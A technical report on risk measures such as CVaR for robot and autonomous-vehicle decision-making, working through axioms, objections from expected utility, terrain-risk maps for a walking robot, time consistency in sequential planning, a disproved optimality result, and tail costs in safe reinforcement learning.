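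CVaR changes more gradually. If the vehicle proceeds, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 3% with a person and 2% with a shadow, so the average is (3 × 1,000 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 600. If it slows, the average is (3 × 100 + 2 × 5) / 5 = 62. For any α above 0.03, the CVaR of slowing is 5 + 2.85/α, so the vehicle stops when α is below 0.19 and slows when α is above 0.19. At α = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary average.

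In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a form of CVaR that is much easier to minimise:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over s of { s + (1/α) · E[max(Z − s, 0)] }

It can be read as someone setting aside an amount s in advance and then paying 1/α for every unit of loss beyond s. For slowing, the expected total is 157 if s is 0, 62 if s is 5 and 100 if s is 100. Setting s to the VaR, here 5, always gives the lowest total. An optimiser can therefore search for the action and s at the same time, without first working out where the tail begins.

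The formula also avoids a common mistake in texts that define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. Wang and Chapman point out that this definition is equivalent only if the loss distribution is continuous at the VaR. The VaR of proceeding is 0, and every possible loss is at least 0, so the definition gives the plain average of 30 instead of 600. Software that used it would report 30 as the CVaR and slow down.

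### The Robot Certification Agency

To decide which measures are sensible, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency. Before an owner may put a robot to work, the agency demands a deposit large enough to cover the losses the robot might cause. The size of the deposit, ρ(Z), is the robot's risk. They assume all losses are measured in money and propose six axioms for ρ.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for the deposit |
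|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more than another needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain cost of c adds exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bZ) = b · ρ(Z) for b ≥ 0 | Doubling every loss doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than their separate deposits |
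| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Robots that always do badly at the same time get no discount |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | It does not matter which events cause the losses |

Artzner and colleagues proposed the first four axioms for finance in 1999, and a measure that satisfies them is called "coherent". Expected loss, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six. Every measure that satisfies all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. The axioms therefore allow a family of measures, from the average to the worst case.

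Mean-variance fails monotonicity, with odd results. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, a robot can use either of two controllers and faces four equally likely disturbances. One controller has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second is never better and sometimes worse. But its losses vary less, so with λ = 1 its mean-variance is 3.4375, against 3.75 for the first, and the robot chooses it. The robot pays for consistency by making its best outcome worse. (Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the only axiom that mean-variance satisfies. It also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant leaves the variance unchanged.)

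Their example against VaR compares two options, each with three outcomes that have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first option has losses of 1, 2 and 3, and the second has losses of 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second and risks losing ten billion to save 0.01. CVaR is about 2.7 for the first option and 6.7 billion for the second. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) makes the same criticism of VaR as a criterion for engineering design.

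This example is persuasive, but it does not illustrate subadditivity, the axiom that VaR breaks. Suppose two robots each have a 4% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and never both cause one. At α = 0.05, each robot has a VaR of 0, but the pair has an 8% chance of a loss and so a VaR of 1,000. If an agency set deposits by VaR, an owner could avoid the deposit by registering the robots separately. The CVaRs are 800 for each robot and 1,000 for the pair, the same figures as in a worked example in *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015).

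Banks face a real version of the agency's demand, since regulators require them to hold capital against possible losses. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international guidelines for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR (which bankers usually call expected shortfall) for assessing market risk. Majumdar and Pavone hope that robotics will settle on a standard in the same way. The precedent is useful because it concerns a working regulator, but a bank's losses are already in money and it can observe new market prices every day, while a carmaker estimating the risk to pedestrians has neither advantage.

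### Money, diversification and the choice of α

A deposit makes sense for a warehouse robot that might break some shelves, but less sense for a robot that might kill someone, because no payment can make up for a death. An engineer who will say only that death is worse than injury can still compute the worst case and VaR, which depend on the ranking of outcomes. Expected loss and CVaR are both averages, so they require the engineer to put a number on death, however uncomfortable that is. The losses need not be measured in money, as long as it makes sense to add them.

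Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity on the grounds that a change of units, such as from dollars to cents, should only rescale the risk. But the axiom also applies when the losses themselves double, and a repair bill twice as large can be more than twice as bad for an owner who cannot pay it. Entropic risk allows for this, so it violates the axiom. In an example from Wang and Chapman, a loss is 1 with probability 20% and 2 with probability 80%. Doubling the loss raises its entropic risk to 3.81, but the axiom would require 3.73.

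Subadditivity relies on the idea that one robot can make up for the failure of another. Two cars that run the same learned component offer little of this protection, because a shape that causes one to fail will probably cause the other to fail too. Comonotone additivity covers the extreme case, in which the losses always rise and fall together, and rightly sets the combined risk equal to the sum of the separate risks. Neither axiom covers failures that make each other worse. For example, if one stalled car blocks the ambulance on its way to a person hit by the other, the joint loss is greater than Z + Z′.

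Diversification may not be meaningful in low-level control. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a humanoid robot that incurs one loss when its torso leans and another when its gaze drifts from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so there are no separate risks to compare with the joint one. They leave open whether designers should drop subadditivity and comonotone additivity for such tasks. If designers did, CVaR would remain usable, but one of the main arguments for preferring it to VaR would no longer apply. The argument that VaR does not measure the size of tail losses would still hold.

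The axioms also don't specify α, and the choice between slowing and stopping at the crossing depends on it. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the same setting. However, people differ, and the people who demonstrate their preferences may not be the ones who bear the risk. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes a study in which Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to human choices in a laboratory task and found that many subjects were highly risk-averse. Their caution in that task is only weak evidence of how much risk they would accept from a car.

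Zeng and Dixit (2025) argue in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* that any α chosen in advance is likely to be wrong, because the designer does not know what conditions the robot will meet. They trained several walking policies for a four-legged robot, each with a different α. The robot then tried the policies on unfamiliar ground and, within about two minutes, settled on the one with the highest average reward. This is a sensible way to find a good gait, but the α it selects does not reflect how much risk anyone is willing to accept. The method also requires learning from bad attempts, which is tolerable for a robot stumbling alone but not for a vehicle near pedestrians. For a vehicle, someone responsible for the public has to choose α, or define the losses so that α is unnecessary.

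### The objection from expected utility

Expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern axiomatised in 1944, takes the second course. It builds caution into the scale used to measure losses, and the agent then minimises the average. If large losses are worse than their nominal size suggests, the agent applies a function φ that rises more steeply as losses grow, and minimises E[φ(Z)]. Squaring the losses at the crossing gives averages of 324 for slowing and 400 for stopping, so the vehicle still slows. Cubing them gives about 30,100 and 8,000, so it stops. Correcting the losses in the table is simpler. Even without φ, stopping has the lower average once the loss from slowing when the shape is a person exceeds 505.

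On this view CVaR is also irrational, because it breaks the independence axiom. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) explains the axiom with a driver who prefers route X to route Y from a certain junction. To reach the junction, the driver must cross a bridge that may be closed, which would force a long detour. The axiom requires the driver to prefer the plan "take X if the bridge is open" to "take Y if the bridge is open". The detour is the same under both plans, so it should not affect the choice between them.

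CVaR can violate this at the crossing. Suppose the vehicle is planning a trip with a 90% chance of a diversion that avoids the crossing at no loss. If it plans to stop at the crossing, it loses 20 on 10% of trips, so the worst 5% all lose 20 and the CVaR is 20. If it plans to slow, it loses 100 on 0.3% of trips, 5 on 9.7% and nothing on the rest, so the CVaR is (0.3 × 100 + 4.7 × 5) / 5 = 10.7. It therefore plans to slow. If it then reaches the crossing and recalculates, the CVaR is 62 for slowing and 20 for stopping, so it stops. The choice changes because the worst 5% of all trips are the worst half of arrivals at the crossing, so the plan in effect used α = 0.5 there, even though the crossing is equally dangerous in both calculations.

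An agent that minimises an average of φ(Z) cannot reverse its choice in this way, because the diversion contributes the same amount to both plans. Over a sequence of decisions, such a reversal is a failure of time consistency. In practice, a certifier who calculates CVaR per trip and a controller that calculates it per crossing can disagree about the right action, even with the same losses, probabilities and α.

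The objection is stronger when the choice is repeated. A fleet that meets 1,000 such shapes and always stops will lose 20,000. If it always slows, and the shapes are independent, its expected loss is about 7,850, with a standard deviation of about 512. Slowing is almost certain to be better, and even the CVaR of the fleet's total loss is only about 8,900. An operator who minimises CVaR at each crossing separately will always stop, and so lose more than twice as much. This extra caution is wasteful if 100 accurately reflects the harm.

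Majumdar and Pavone reply that adjusting the losses can turn into "cost function hacking", and that careless adjustments may make a robot behave irrationally. This objection has some merit, because the α in CVaR is a single number with a plain meaning, the share of worst cases, whereas φ is a whole curve. Wang and Chapman also find CVaR easier to explain than entropic risk, whose θ has no such direct interpretation. But CVaR does not prevent hacking, since an engineer who wants the vehicle to slow down can raise α to 0.2 just as easily as they can reduce a loss. Majumdar and Pavone add that people's choices often conflict with expected utility, as the economist Maurice Allais showed, but it doesn't follow that a robot should copy those choices.

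The economist Menahem Yaari offered a more principled alternative in 1987. His dual theory transforms the probabilities but not the losses, and replaces the independence axiom with a parallel one about combining amounts instead of chances. *Finding Risk-Averse Shortest Path with Time-dependent Stochastic Costs* (2017) lists Yaari's model alongside CVaR and expected utility as criteria that respect stochastic dominance. If, for every level of loss, one action is no more likely than another to exceed that level, such criteria never rank it as worse.

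CVaR fits Yaari's scheme exactly. It multiplies the probability of exceeding each loss by 1/α, up to a maximum of 1, so at α = 0.05 a 3% chance counts as 60%. The CVaR of slowing is then 5 + 0.6 × 95 = 62, as before. A vehicle that minimises CVaR therefore acts as though the shape were probably a person. A critic might fairly ask why engineers should calibrate the 3% so carefully if the vehicle will treat it as 60%. One answer is that the 3% may be wrong, and every coherent measure is also a worst-case average over a set of probability distributions.

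The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the independence axiom as a requirement of rationality. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a reasonable person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is, and that assigning values to the separate outcomes cannot capture this. In her theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements, each with a weight that depends on its probability and the person's attitude to risk. (*Ambiguity aversion* describes a related theory, Choquet expected utility, which also works upwards from the worst outcome.) For slowing, the worst outcome is 100, and there is a 97% chance of improving on it by 95. CVaR gives that improvement a weight of only 40%, and 100 − 0.4 × 95 is again 62.

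Buchak's argument is convincing when a person chooses a gamble for themselves. It is harder to apply to a vehicle, which has no attitude to risk of its own and imposes losses on passengers and pedestrians whose attitudes may differ. The argument also does not resolve the conflict between the certifier and the controller.

Many engineers avoid choosing between expected loss and CVaR by minimising the first subject to a limit on the second. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) treats utility and CVaR as answers to different questions and suggests combining them in this way. At the crossing, a CVaR limit of 50 rules out everything except stopping, while a limit of 100 permits slowing, which has the lower average loss. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (Andrieu, De Lara and Seck, 2009) shows that someone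 who follows such a rule behaves like a pessimist who considers a family of utility functions and is especially averse to losses. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula suggests why. If s were fixed, minimising CVaR would be the same as maximising an ordinary expected utility that counts every unit of loss above s 1/α times. Independence fails only because the best s depends on the action.

The objection seems right for frequent, independent decisions with accurately stated losses and reliable probabilities, and expected loss is the better rule there. The case for CVaR is stronger when a single error would affect the whole fleet. If one in five of those shapes were really people, the total loss from always slowing would be about 24,000 over 1,000 crossings instead of 7,850, and the error would not average out over repeated crossings.

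### How few cases a tail contains

To estimate CVaR from n trials, an engineer sorts the losses and averages the worst αn of them. With 10,000 trials and α = 0.001, that means the ten largest losses. Suppose a rare accident has a loss of 1,000,000 and happens once in 20,000 trials on average. It should add 50,000 to the CVaR, but no set of 10,000 trials can produce that figure. There is a 61% chance that the trials include no such accident, in which case it adds nothing to the estimate, and even a single accident adds 100,000.

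Less extreme tails have the same problem when the sample is small. In 100 trials at the crossing, there is a 4.8% chance of seeing no people. The estimated CVaR of proceeding would then be 0, and the vehicle would drive on.

Engineers can estimate CVaR from less data if they assume a shape for the distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, CVaR at α = 0.05 is μ + 2.06σ, and at α = 0.001 it is μ + 3.37σ. The whole sample then contributes to the estimate, but the estimate can be wrong if the real tail doesn't fit the assumed shape. Proceeding at the crossing has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 171, so the formula gives a CVaR of 382 at α = 0.05, when the true figure is 600.

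The shortage also affects training. Zeng and Dixit explain that a robot trained directly to minimise CVaR learns little from its successes, because they lie outside the tail. They instead maximise the average reward subject to a CVaR constraint, so that the robot learns from every attempt. Their comparison of training methods used α = 0.25, a far wider tail than a safety engineer would normally consider. They trained 2,048 simulated robots in parallel for about 15 minutes. Simulation can produce plenty of tail data, but only for the kinds of failure that someone has put into the simulator. In tests under disturbances, their policies achieved almost twice the average and tail performance of a standard method.

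### Terrain maps for a walking robot

The best-documented field use of CVaR in robotics is a series of experiments with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In *Learning Risk-aware Costmaps for Traversability in Challenging Environments* (2021), Fan, Dey and colleagues sent Spot through six underground sites, including an abandoned subway station, a limestone cave and two lava tubes. The robot covered about 4.3 kilometres in a little over four hours and collected 7,741 samples. Each sample included a lidar scan and a map of the ground around the robot, with a loss from 0 (safe) to 1 (lethal) for each ten-centimetre cell. A neural network learned to predict the VaR and CVaR of each cell's loss from the scan, for any α the operator chose.

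One scan shows a wall of cinder blocks 15 to 20 centimetres high. Spot can usually climb over such a wall, but this time it tripped and fell. As Fan and colleagues reduced α from 0.9 to 0.1, the predicted CVaR rose much more sharply at the wall than elsewhere on the map. A planner that used the average might cross the wall, while a more cautious one would go round. The network produced a map in 49 milliseconds, compared with 242 for the hand-built method, and predicted the tail more accurately than that method or two simpler networks.

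The predictions were worst for the thinnest tails. On familiar sites they explained most of the variation at moderate values of α, but the share they explained fell towards zero as α approached 0.1 and 0.05. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the cap on losses, since many cells reach the maximum of 1 at those levels. The fit was also worse in the limestone cave, the most dangerous site, when they left it out of training.

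There are more serious reasons for caution. The losses came from a geometric analysis of slopes, steps and obstacles, so the network learned the tail of losses calculated by another program, not of losses from actual falls. It also learned to remove false obstacles caused by sensor noise because they appeared so rarely. This made the maps cleaner, but the network might also remove a real hazard that appeared just as rarely. CVaR is the mean of the tail losses, but the network fitted its estimate by minimising the absolute error, which generally yields their median. The median can be far too low when a few losses are much larger than the rest.

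*STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete navigation system that used CVaR, assuming normally distributed losses, on Spot and a wheeled robot. In 50 simulated runs to a goal eight metres away, the planner took short routes when α was close to 1 and long detours over safer ground when α was 0.05. If a robot became trapped, the software could gradually reduce its caution until it found a way out. The team used the system in the final of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, where the robots navigated narrow corridors, rubble and a small cave. The paper illustrates these results with maps and photographs, but gives no failure rate and no field comparison with a planner that minimised the average loss. The competition therefore shows that CVaR can run on a real robot, but not that it made the robot safer.

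More recent systems have changed where the losses come from. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) learns them from the routes that expert drivers chose off road, and its network predicts a distribution of losses for each patch of ground. The paper names the average and CVaR as the two usual ways to turn such a distribution into one number for the planner. *EGT* (2026) predicts what will happen when a particular robot and controller follow a given path, so slipping or tipping over counts when it stops the robot from keeping to the path or making progress. This measures the failures that matter more directly than a score for steepness does. In hardware tests of *TravSUITE*, the robot made 80% fewer navigation errors and drove 5% faster, but the system combined the risk estimates with a method for filling in unseen parts of the map, and these figures do not separate their effects.

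## Risk over a sequence of decisions

A terrain map gives the planner a risk for each patch of ground, but a route crosses many patches and the robot can change course along the way. Adding up the CVaR of each patch on a route usually overstates the CVaR of the whole route, because the worst outcomes on different patches rarely all happen on the same run. The planner needs the distribution of the total loss, which depends on decisions the robot has yet to make.

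### Markov decision processes

Engineers usually model a sequence of decisions as a Markov decision process. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a loss for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the first state and of each next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

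If the agent cares only about its average total loss, it can find the best policy by working backwards, a method called dynamic programming. Let V_t(s) be the lowest average loss that it can achieve from state s at time t until the end. Then

V_t(s) = min over a { c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′) }

where c is the immediate loss and the sum runs over the next states s′. The calculation starts at the last step, where V_{t+1} is 0. With 100 states, 3 actions and 50 steps, it takes about 1.5 million multiplications, whereas checking every policy would mean comparing 3^5000 of them.

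An agent that minimizes average total loss can solve each state separately and ignore its history, because the average total loss is an average of the average losses from each possible next state. Lowering any one of those averages can only lower the overall average. CVaR lacks this property because the worst 5% of all outcomes may include most of the outcomes that follow one next state and none that follow another.

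### Time consistency

In an example based on one from Majumdar and Pavone, α = 2/3 and a plan leads to one of two equally likely states. In the first, the loss is 20, −20 or −20 with equal probability (a negative loss is a gain). In the second, it is 2, −2 or −2, again with equal probability. The agent accepts a plan only if its CVaR is 0 or less.

In the first state, the worst two thirds of the outcomes are 20 and −20, so the CVaR is 0. In the second, they are 2 and −2, so the CVaR is also 0. The agent would accept the plan in either state. At the start, however, all six outcomes are possible and equally likely, and the worst four are 20, 2, −2 and −2. Their average is 4.5, so the agent rejects a plan it is certain to find acceptable one step later.

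A risk measure is time consistent if, for any two plans with the same losses up to some time, a plan that is no riskier than the other in every state the agent might then be in is also no riskier at the start. CVaR breaks this rule when the risky plan is compared with a certain loss of 1. The risky plan's CVaR is 0 in both later states, which is better than 1, but 4.5 at the start, which is worse. The vehicle that planned to slow at the crossing but stopped when it got there had the same problem.

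The inconsistency comes from using α = 2/3 again in the later states. The four worst outcomes include only one of the three from the first state but all three from the second. When risk is assessed from the start, the relevant tail probability is therefore 1/3 in the first state and 1 in the second.

Most robots replan constantly as new sensor data arrive, and an inconsistent risk measure gives them a different objective each time. Majumdar and Pavone warn that a robot using such a measure may deliberately seek losses, or treat a problem as solvable within its risk limit when no outcome would satisfy that limit. For a short task with a complete plan, a machine can reasonably keep to its original plan even if a new calculation would favour another.

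### Nesting one-step risks

One remedy is to apply the risk measure ρ at every step, to the immediate loss plus the risk of everything after it:

ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + ρ(Z₃ + …)))

Andrzej Ruszczyński showed in 2010 that this construction is time consistent and that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this form. The construction also restores dynamic programming, because ρ replaces the average in the backward calculation. In the example, the nested CVaR is 0 in both later states and therefore at the start, so the agent accepts the plan at every stage.

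However, the nested risk is hard to interpret. Suppose a loss of 1,000 occurs only if two independent faults happen in a row, each with a probability of 5%, and α is 0.05. After the first fault, the worst 5% of outcomes all involve the second, so the risk is 1,000. Before the first fault, the worst 5% all involve that fault, so the nested risk is still 1,000. Yet the loss has a probability of only 1 in 400, and the CVaR of the total loss is 50. If the loss required a third such fault, the nested risk would still be 1,000, but the ordinary CVaR would be 2.5. In the earlier example, the nested risk was lower than the ordinary CVaR, 0 instead of 4.5, so a limit on one does not imply any particular limit on the other.

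Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat controlling the risk of the total outcome and controlling risk at every step as separate modelling choices. Controlling only the total may let an agent enter very dangerous states, as long as it does so rarely enough, while controlling every step may make it too cautious. They also show that, in the worst case, the number of simulated samples needed for nested CVaR grows with 1/α², so reducing α from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies that number by 100.

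Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for sequential tasks, though they acknowledge that it is harder to interpret. Nesting is a poor basis for certification because a regulator who limits the harm per trip needs to know the risk of a whole trip. Entropic risk removes the need to choose between the nested and total versions, which are equal without discounting because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Its parameter θ is hard to interpret, but Santos and colleagues note that a policy based on the current state and time is enough.

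### Keeping track of the loss so far

Another remedy keeps the CVaR of the total loss as the objective and gives the agent more information. Once the budget (the amount set aside in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula) is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average overshoot, which dynamic programming can do if the agent knows how much of the budget is left. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott therefore added the running total of losses to the state and proved that the best policy for this larger state is also the best for CVaR. The last step is to search for the best starting budget.

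The effect is visible if the crossing is the last decision of a trip. The table gives the average overshoot for three remaining budgets.

| Budget left | Proceed | Slow | Stop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 0 | 0 | Slow or stop |
| 20 | 29.4 | 2.4 | 0 | Stop |
| 0 | 30 | 7.85 | 20 | Slow |

With 20 left in its loss budget, the vehicle stops, because stopping is certain to keep it within budget. With nothing left, every further unit of loss counts equally, so the vehicle minimises the average loss by slowing down instead. This is correct for the CVaR of the trip, but it means that a pedestrian faces more danger because the vehicle lost time earlier. A designer who finds that unacceptable should track delay and injury separately, since no choice of α will fix it.

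The running total can take any value, so adding it makes the problem much larger. Many researchers therefore considered the method impractical and looked for a variable with a smaller range to add instead.

### Keeping track of the risk level

In 2015, Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone proposed adding the current risk level, which is the tail probability adjusted for what has happened so far (1/3 and 1 in the two-state example). They built on a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler:

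CVaR_α(Z) = max over ζ { Σ ζ_s · CVaR_{αζ_s/p_s}(Z | s) }

Here p_s is the probability of next state s, and ζ_s is the share of the tail that falls in that state. The shares add up to 1, and each is at most p_s/α. In the example the shares are 1/4 and 3/4, so the formula gives (1/4) · 20 + (3/4) · (−2/3) = 4.5, as it should.

Risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, so their range is easy to divide into a grid. The method also seemed to give the best policy for every risk level α in a single calculation. A series of later algorithms built on it, and other researchers used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles among human drivers. Researchers generally believed that a fine enough grid would bring the answer as close to the optimum as needed.

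Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* with an example small enough to check by hand. They use rewards, which this report converts to losses. An agent with α = 0.5 starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first, it can decline a gamble and lose nothing, or accept it and face a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of gaining 100. In the second, it has no choice, and its loss is −10 (a gain of 10).

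If the agent's policy is to gamble, the worst half of all outcomes is a 20% chance of losing 50 and a 30% chance of gaining 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 14. If its policy is to decline, the worst half consists entirely of the first state and the CVaR is 0, so declining is best. Chow and colleagues' method gives −4, which no policy can achieve.

The next table shows where the −4 comes from. Each row is a possible value of ζ for the first state, and the entries are the values of the sum in the Pflug–Pichler formula.

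| Share of the tail in the first state | Gamble | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | −40 | 0 |

The true CVaR of a policy is the highest number in its column, 14 or 0, and the agent should choose the column where that number is lowest. Chow and colleagues swapped the two steps. Their method takes the lowest number in each row, which gives −6, −4 and −40, and then the highest of those, −4. In effect, this lets the agent choose its action after learning which outcomes will count as the tail, information that a real agent doesn't have. A finer grid adds rows but leaves the steps in the wrong order, so the answer stays at −4.

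In this example the method gives a wrong value, and in another it also selects a wrong policy. It calculates a CVaR of −100 for that policy, but the true CVaR is 0, which is worse than the −50 that a different policy achieves. Hau and colleagues show that the gap between the selected policy and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

Much of the earlier theory still holds. The Pflug–Pichler formula remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, because there is no choice of action to put in the wrong order. Methods that track the loss so far are also unaffected. VaR is unaffected too, which is surprising given its other faults. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition finds the best policy for VaR, because the form of its formula means that swapping the steps does not change the answer.

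### Why the risk level fails, and a return to the running total

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to contradictory risk levels. They re-examined a version of the example with three actions in the first state. At α = 0.5, the calculation assigns the agent a risk level of 0.5 in that state, where the policy prescribes the second action. If the agent takes that action, however, the worst half of all outcomes lies entirely in that state. This corresponds to a risk level of 1, at which the policy prescribes the first action, so no single risk level is consistent with both the policy and its actual tail.

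They also proved that the calculated value is never worse than the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

Even a better algorithm cannot produce one policy that is optimal for every α. In the same example, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the first state at a risk level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. A policy based only on the state and the risk level cannot match all three. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each α of interest.

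*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) removes a practical difficulty with the running total. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives no signal until it learns its overshoot at the end, so it is hard to work out which action caused the overshoot. Muni and colleagues instead penalize each step by the overshoot it adds. With a budget of 20 and losses of 5, 100 and 5, the penalties are 0, 85 and 5, instead of a single penalty of 90 at the end. Because the total penalty is the same, the best policy does not change.

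Their method also needs a grid, but here a finer one does help. Rounding the budget up and down gives an upper and a lower bound on the best CVaR. The error is at most the grid spacing times γ/((1 − γ)α), where the discount factor γ gives later losses less weight. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05 the multiplier is 1,980, so a useful guarantee may require a very fine grid. One run covers every α. This does not conflict with Godbout and Durand's result, because the policy depends on the remaining budget and each α has its own best starting budget.

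Muni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a crater. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and when α reached about 0.5 to 0.6, it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. The test used a small grid world, and the method stored a table entry for every state and budget. They have not yet combined the method with neural networks, which a robot with cameras would need.

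### Learning the whole distribution

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error when nobody can write down the transition probabilities. The usual algorithms learn the average future loss of each action. Distributional reinforcement learning instead learns the whole probability distribution Z(s, a) of that loss, using the relation

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as c(s, a) + γ · Z(s′, a′)

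where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The agent compares its current distribution for an action with the loss it then observes plus its distribution for the next state, and adjusts the first towards the second.

Algorithms differ in how they store the distribution. C51 fixes a list of possible losses and learns their probabilities, while QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the losses, which are quantiles of the distribution. IQN trains a network that outputs any quantile on request. To learn a quantile, the algorithm penalises underestimates and overestimates differently, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. For the 90% quantile, the penalty for guessing too low is nine times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where 10% of losses lie above it. The average of the highest quantiles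 then approximates CVaR. With 32 quantiles and α = 0.1, that average uses only three or four numbers.

An agent that picks the action with the lowest CVaR at every step ignores the loss so far and applies the same α afresh each time. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik that the resulting policy is optimal for neither nested CVaR nor the CVaR of the total loss. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* that existing methods typically train with a fixed or random α, then adjust the risk level in use through hand-tuned settings or sensor signals.

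The learned distribution may also be wrong. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, trained C51, QR-DQN and IQN agents on three simplified Atari games and looked for states where the agent predicted different kinds of risk for its two best actions. Prasad then restarted the game from each state 2,000 times per action and compared the real outcomes. Across 33 training runs, these tests refuted 40–95% of the strongest predicted differences and confirmed almost none. Shuffling the QR-DQN agents' predictions among the tested states gave about the same refutation rate, 81% against 79%.

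These games seem to contain few real differences of this kind, so the result is mainly about false alarms. In a game built to give the agent a choice between a safe reward and a visible gamble, the same audit confirmed 97% of the claims. Distributional learning can therefore detect risk that is plain in the data, but it can also produce a convincing spread where there is little risk to detect. Acting on the CVaR estimates in the Atari games had effects ranging from helpful to significantly worse than chance.

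### Average and tail in a recent experiment

Most safe reinforcement learning limits the average cost per attempt but not the cost of the worst attempts. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the difference between average and worst-case costs for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. Each attempt lasted up to 1,000 steps, safety violations added to its cost, and the cost budget was 25. They ran every trained policy 100 times and averaged the ten highest-cost attempts to estimate CVaR at α = 0.1. The results below are for the task that all five algorithms attempted.

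| Algorithm | Task reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

Only CPO kept its average cost within the budget, but the worst 10% of its attempts still had costs more than five times the budget and accounted for almost three quarters of its total cost. CPO also did very little of the task. *BCPPO* (2026) similarly reports that 18 of 175 trained policies met their budget on average but exceeded it in the tail.

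Tetteh and Fleming then tried several ways to reduce the tail cost, including learning 32 quantiles of the future cost and penalising the highest. As they strengthened the penalty, the reward fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. On simulated walking and running tasks, where the cost counted steps above a speed limit, a similar quantile method brought the tail cost within budget without losing the reward. Ordinary algorithms trained with a stricter limit on the average cost also achieved this.

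The choice of risk measure thus mattered less than the task. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its tail risk only if it can reliably complete the task safely, which was possible in the running tasks but rare among dense hazards. This explanation fits their data, but they did not isolate the cause. If it is right, a designer who cannot keep tail risk within the limit may need to change the robot's speed, sensors or surroundings instead of its objective.

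### When an optimality proof turns out to be wrong

For eight years, engineers could cite a published theorem that the risk-level method finds the safest policy as measured by CVaR. The counterexample removes that justification, so an assurance case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough) that relied on the theorem now needs other evidence for that step. The method's policy may still be a good one in many problems, and the counterexample does not show that any vehicle planned with the method behaved dangerously.

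The standard numerical check of refining the grid until the answer stops changing would not have caught this error, because the answer converges to the wrong value. A developer who reported the planner's own CVaR as a safety estimate would have understated the risk.

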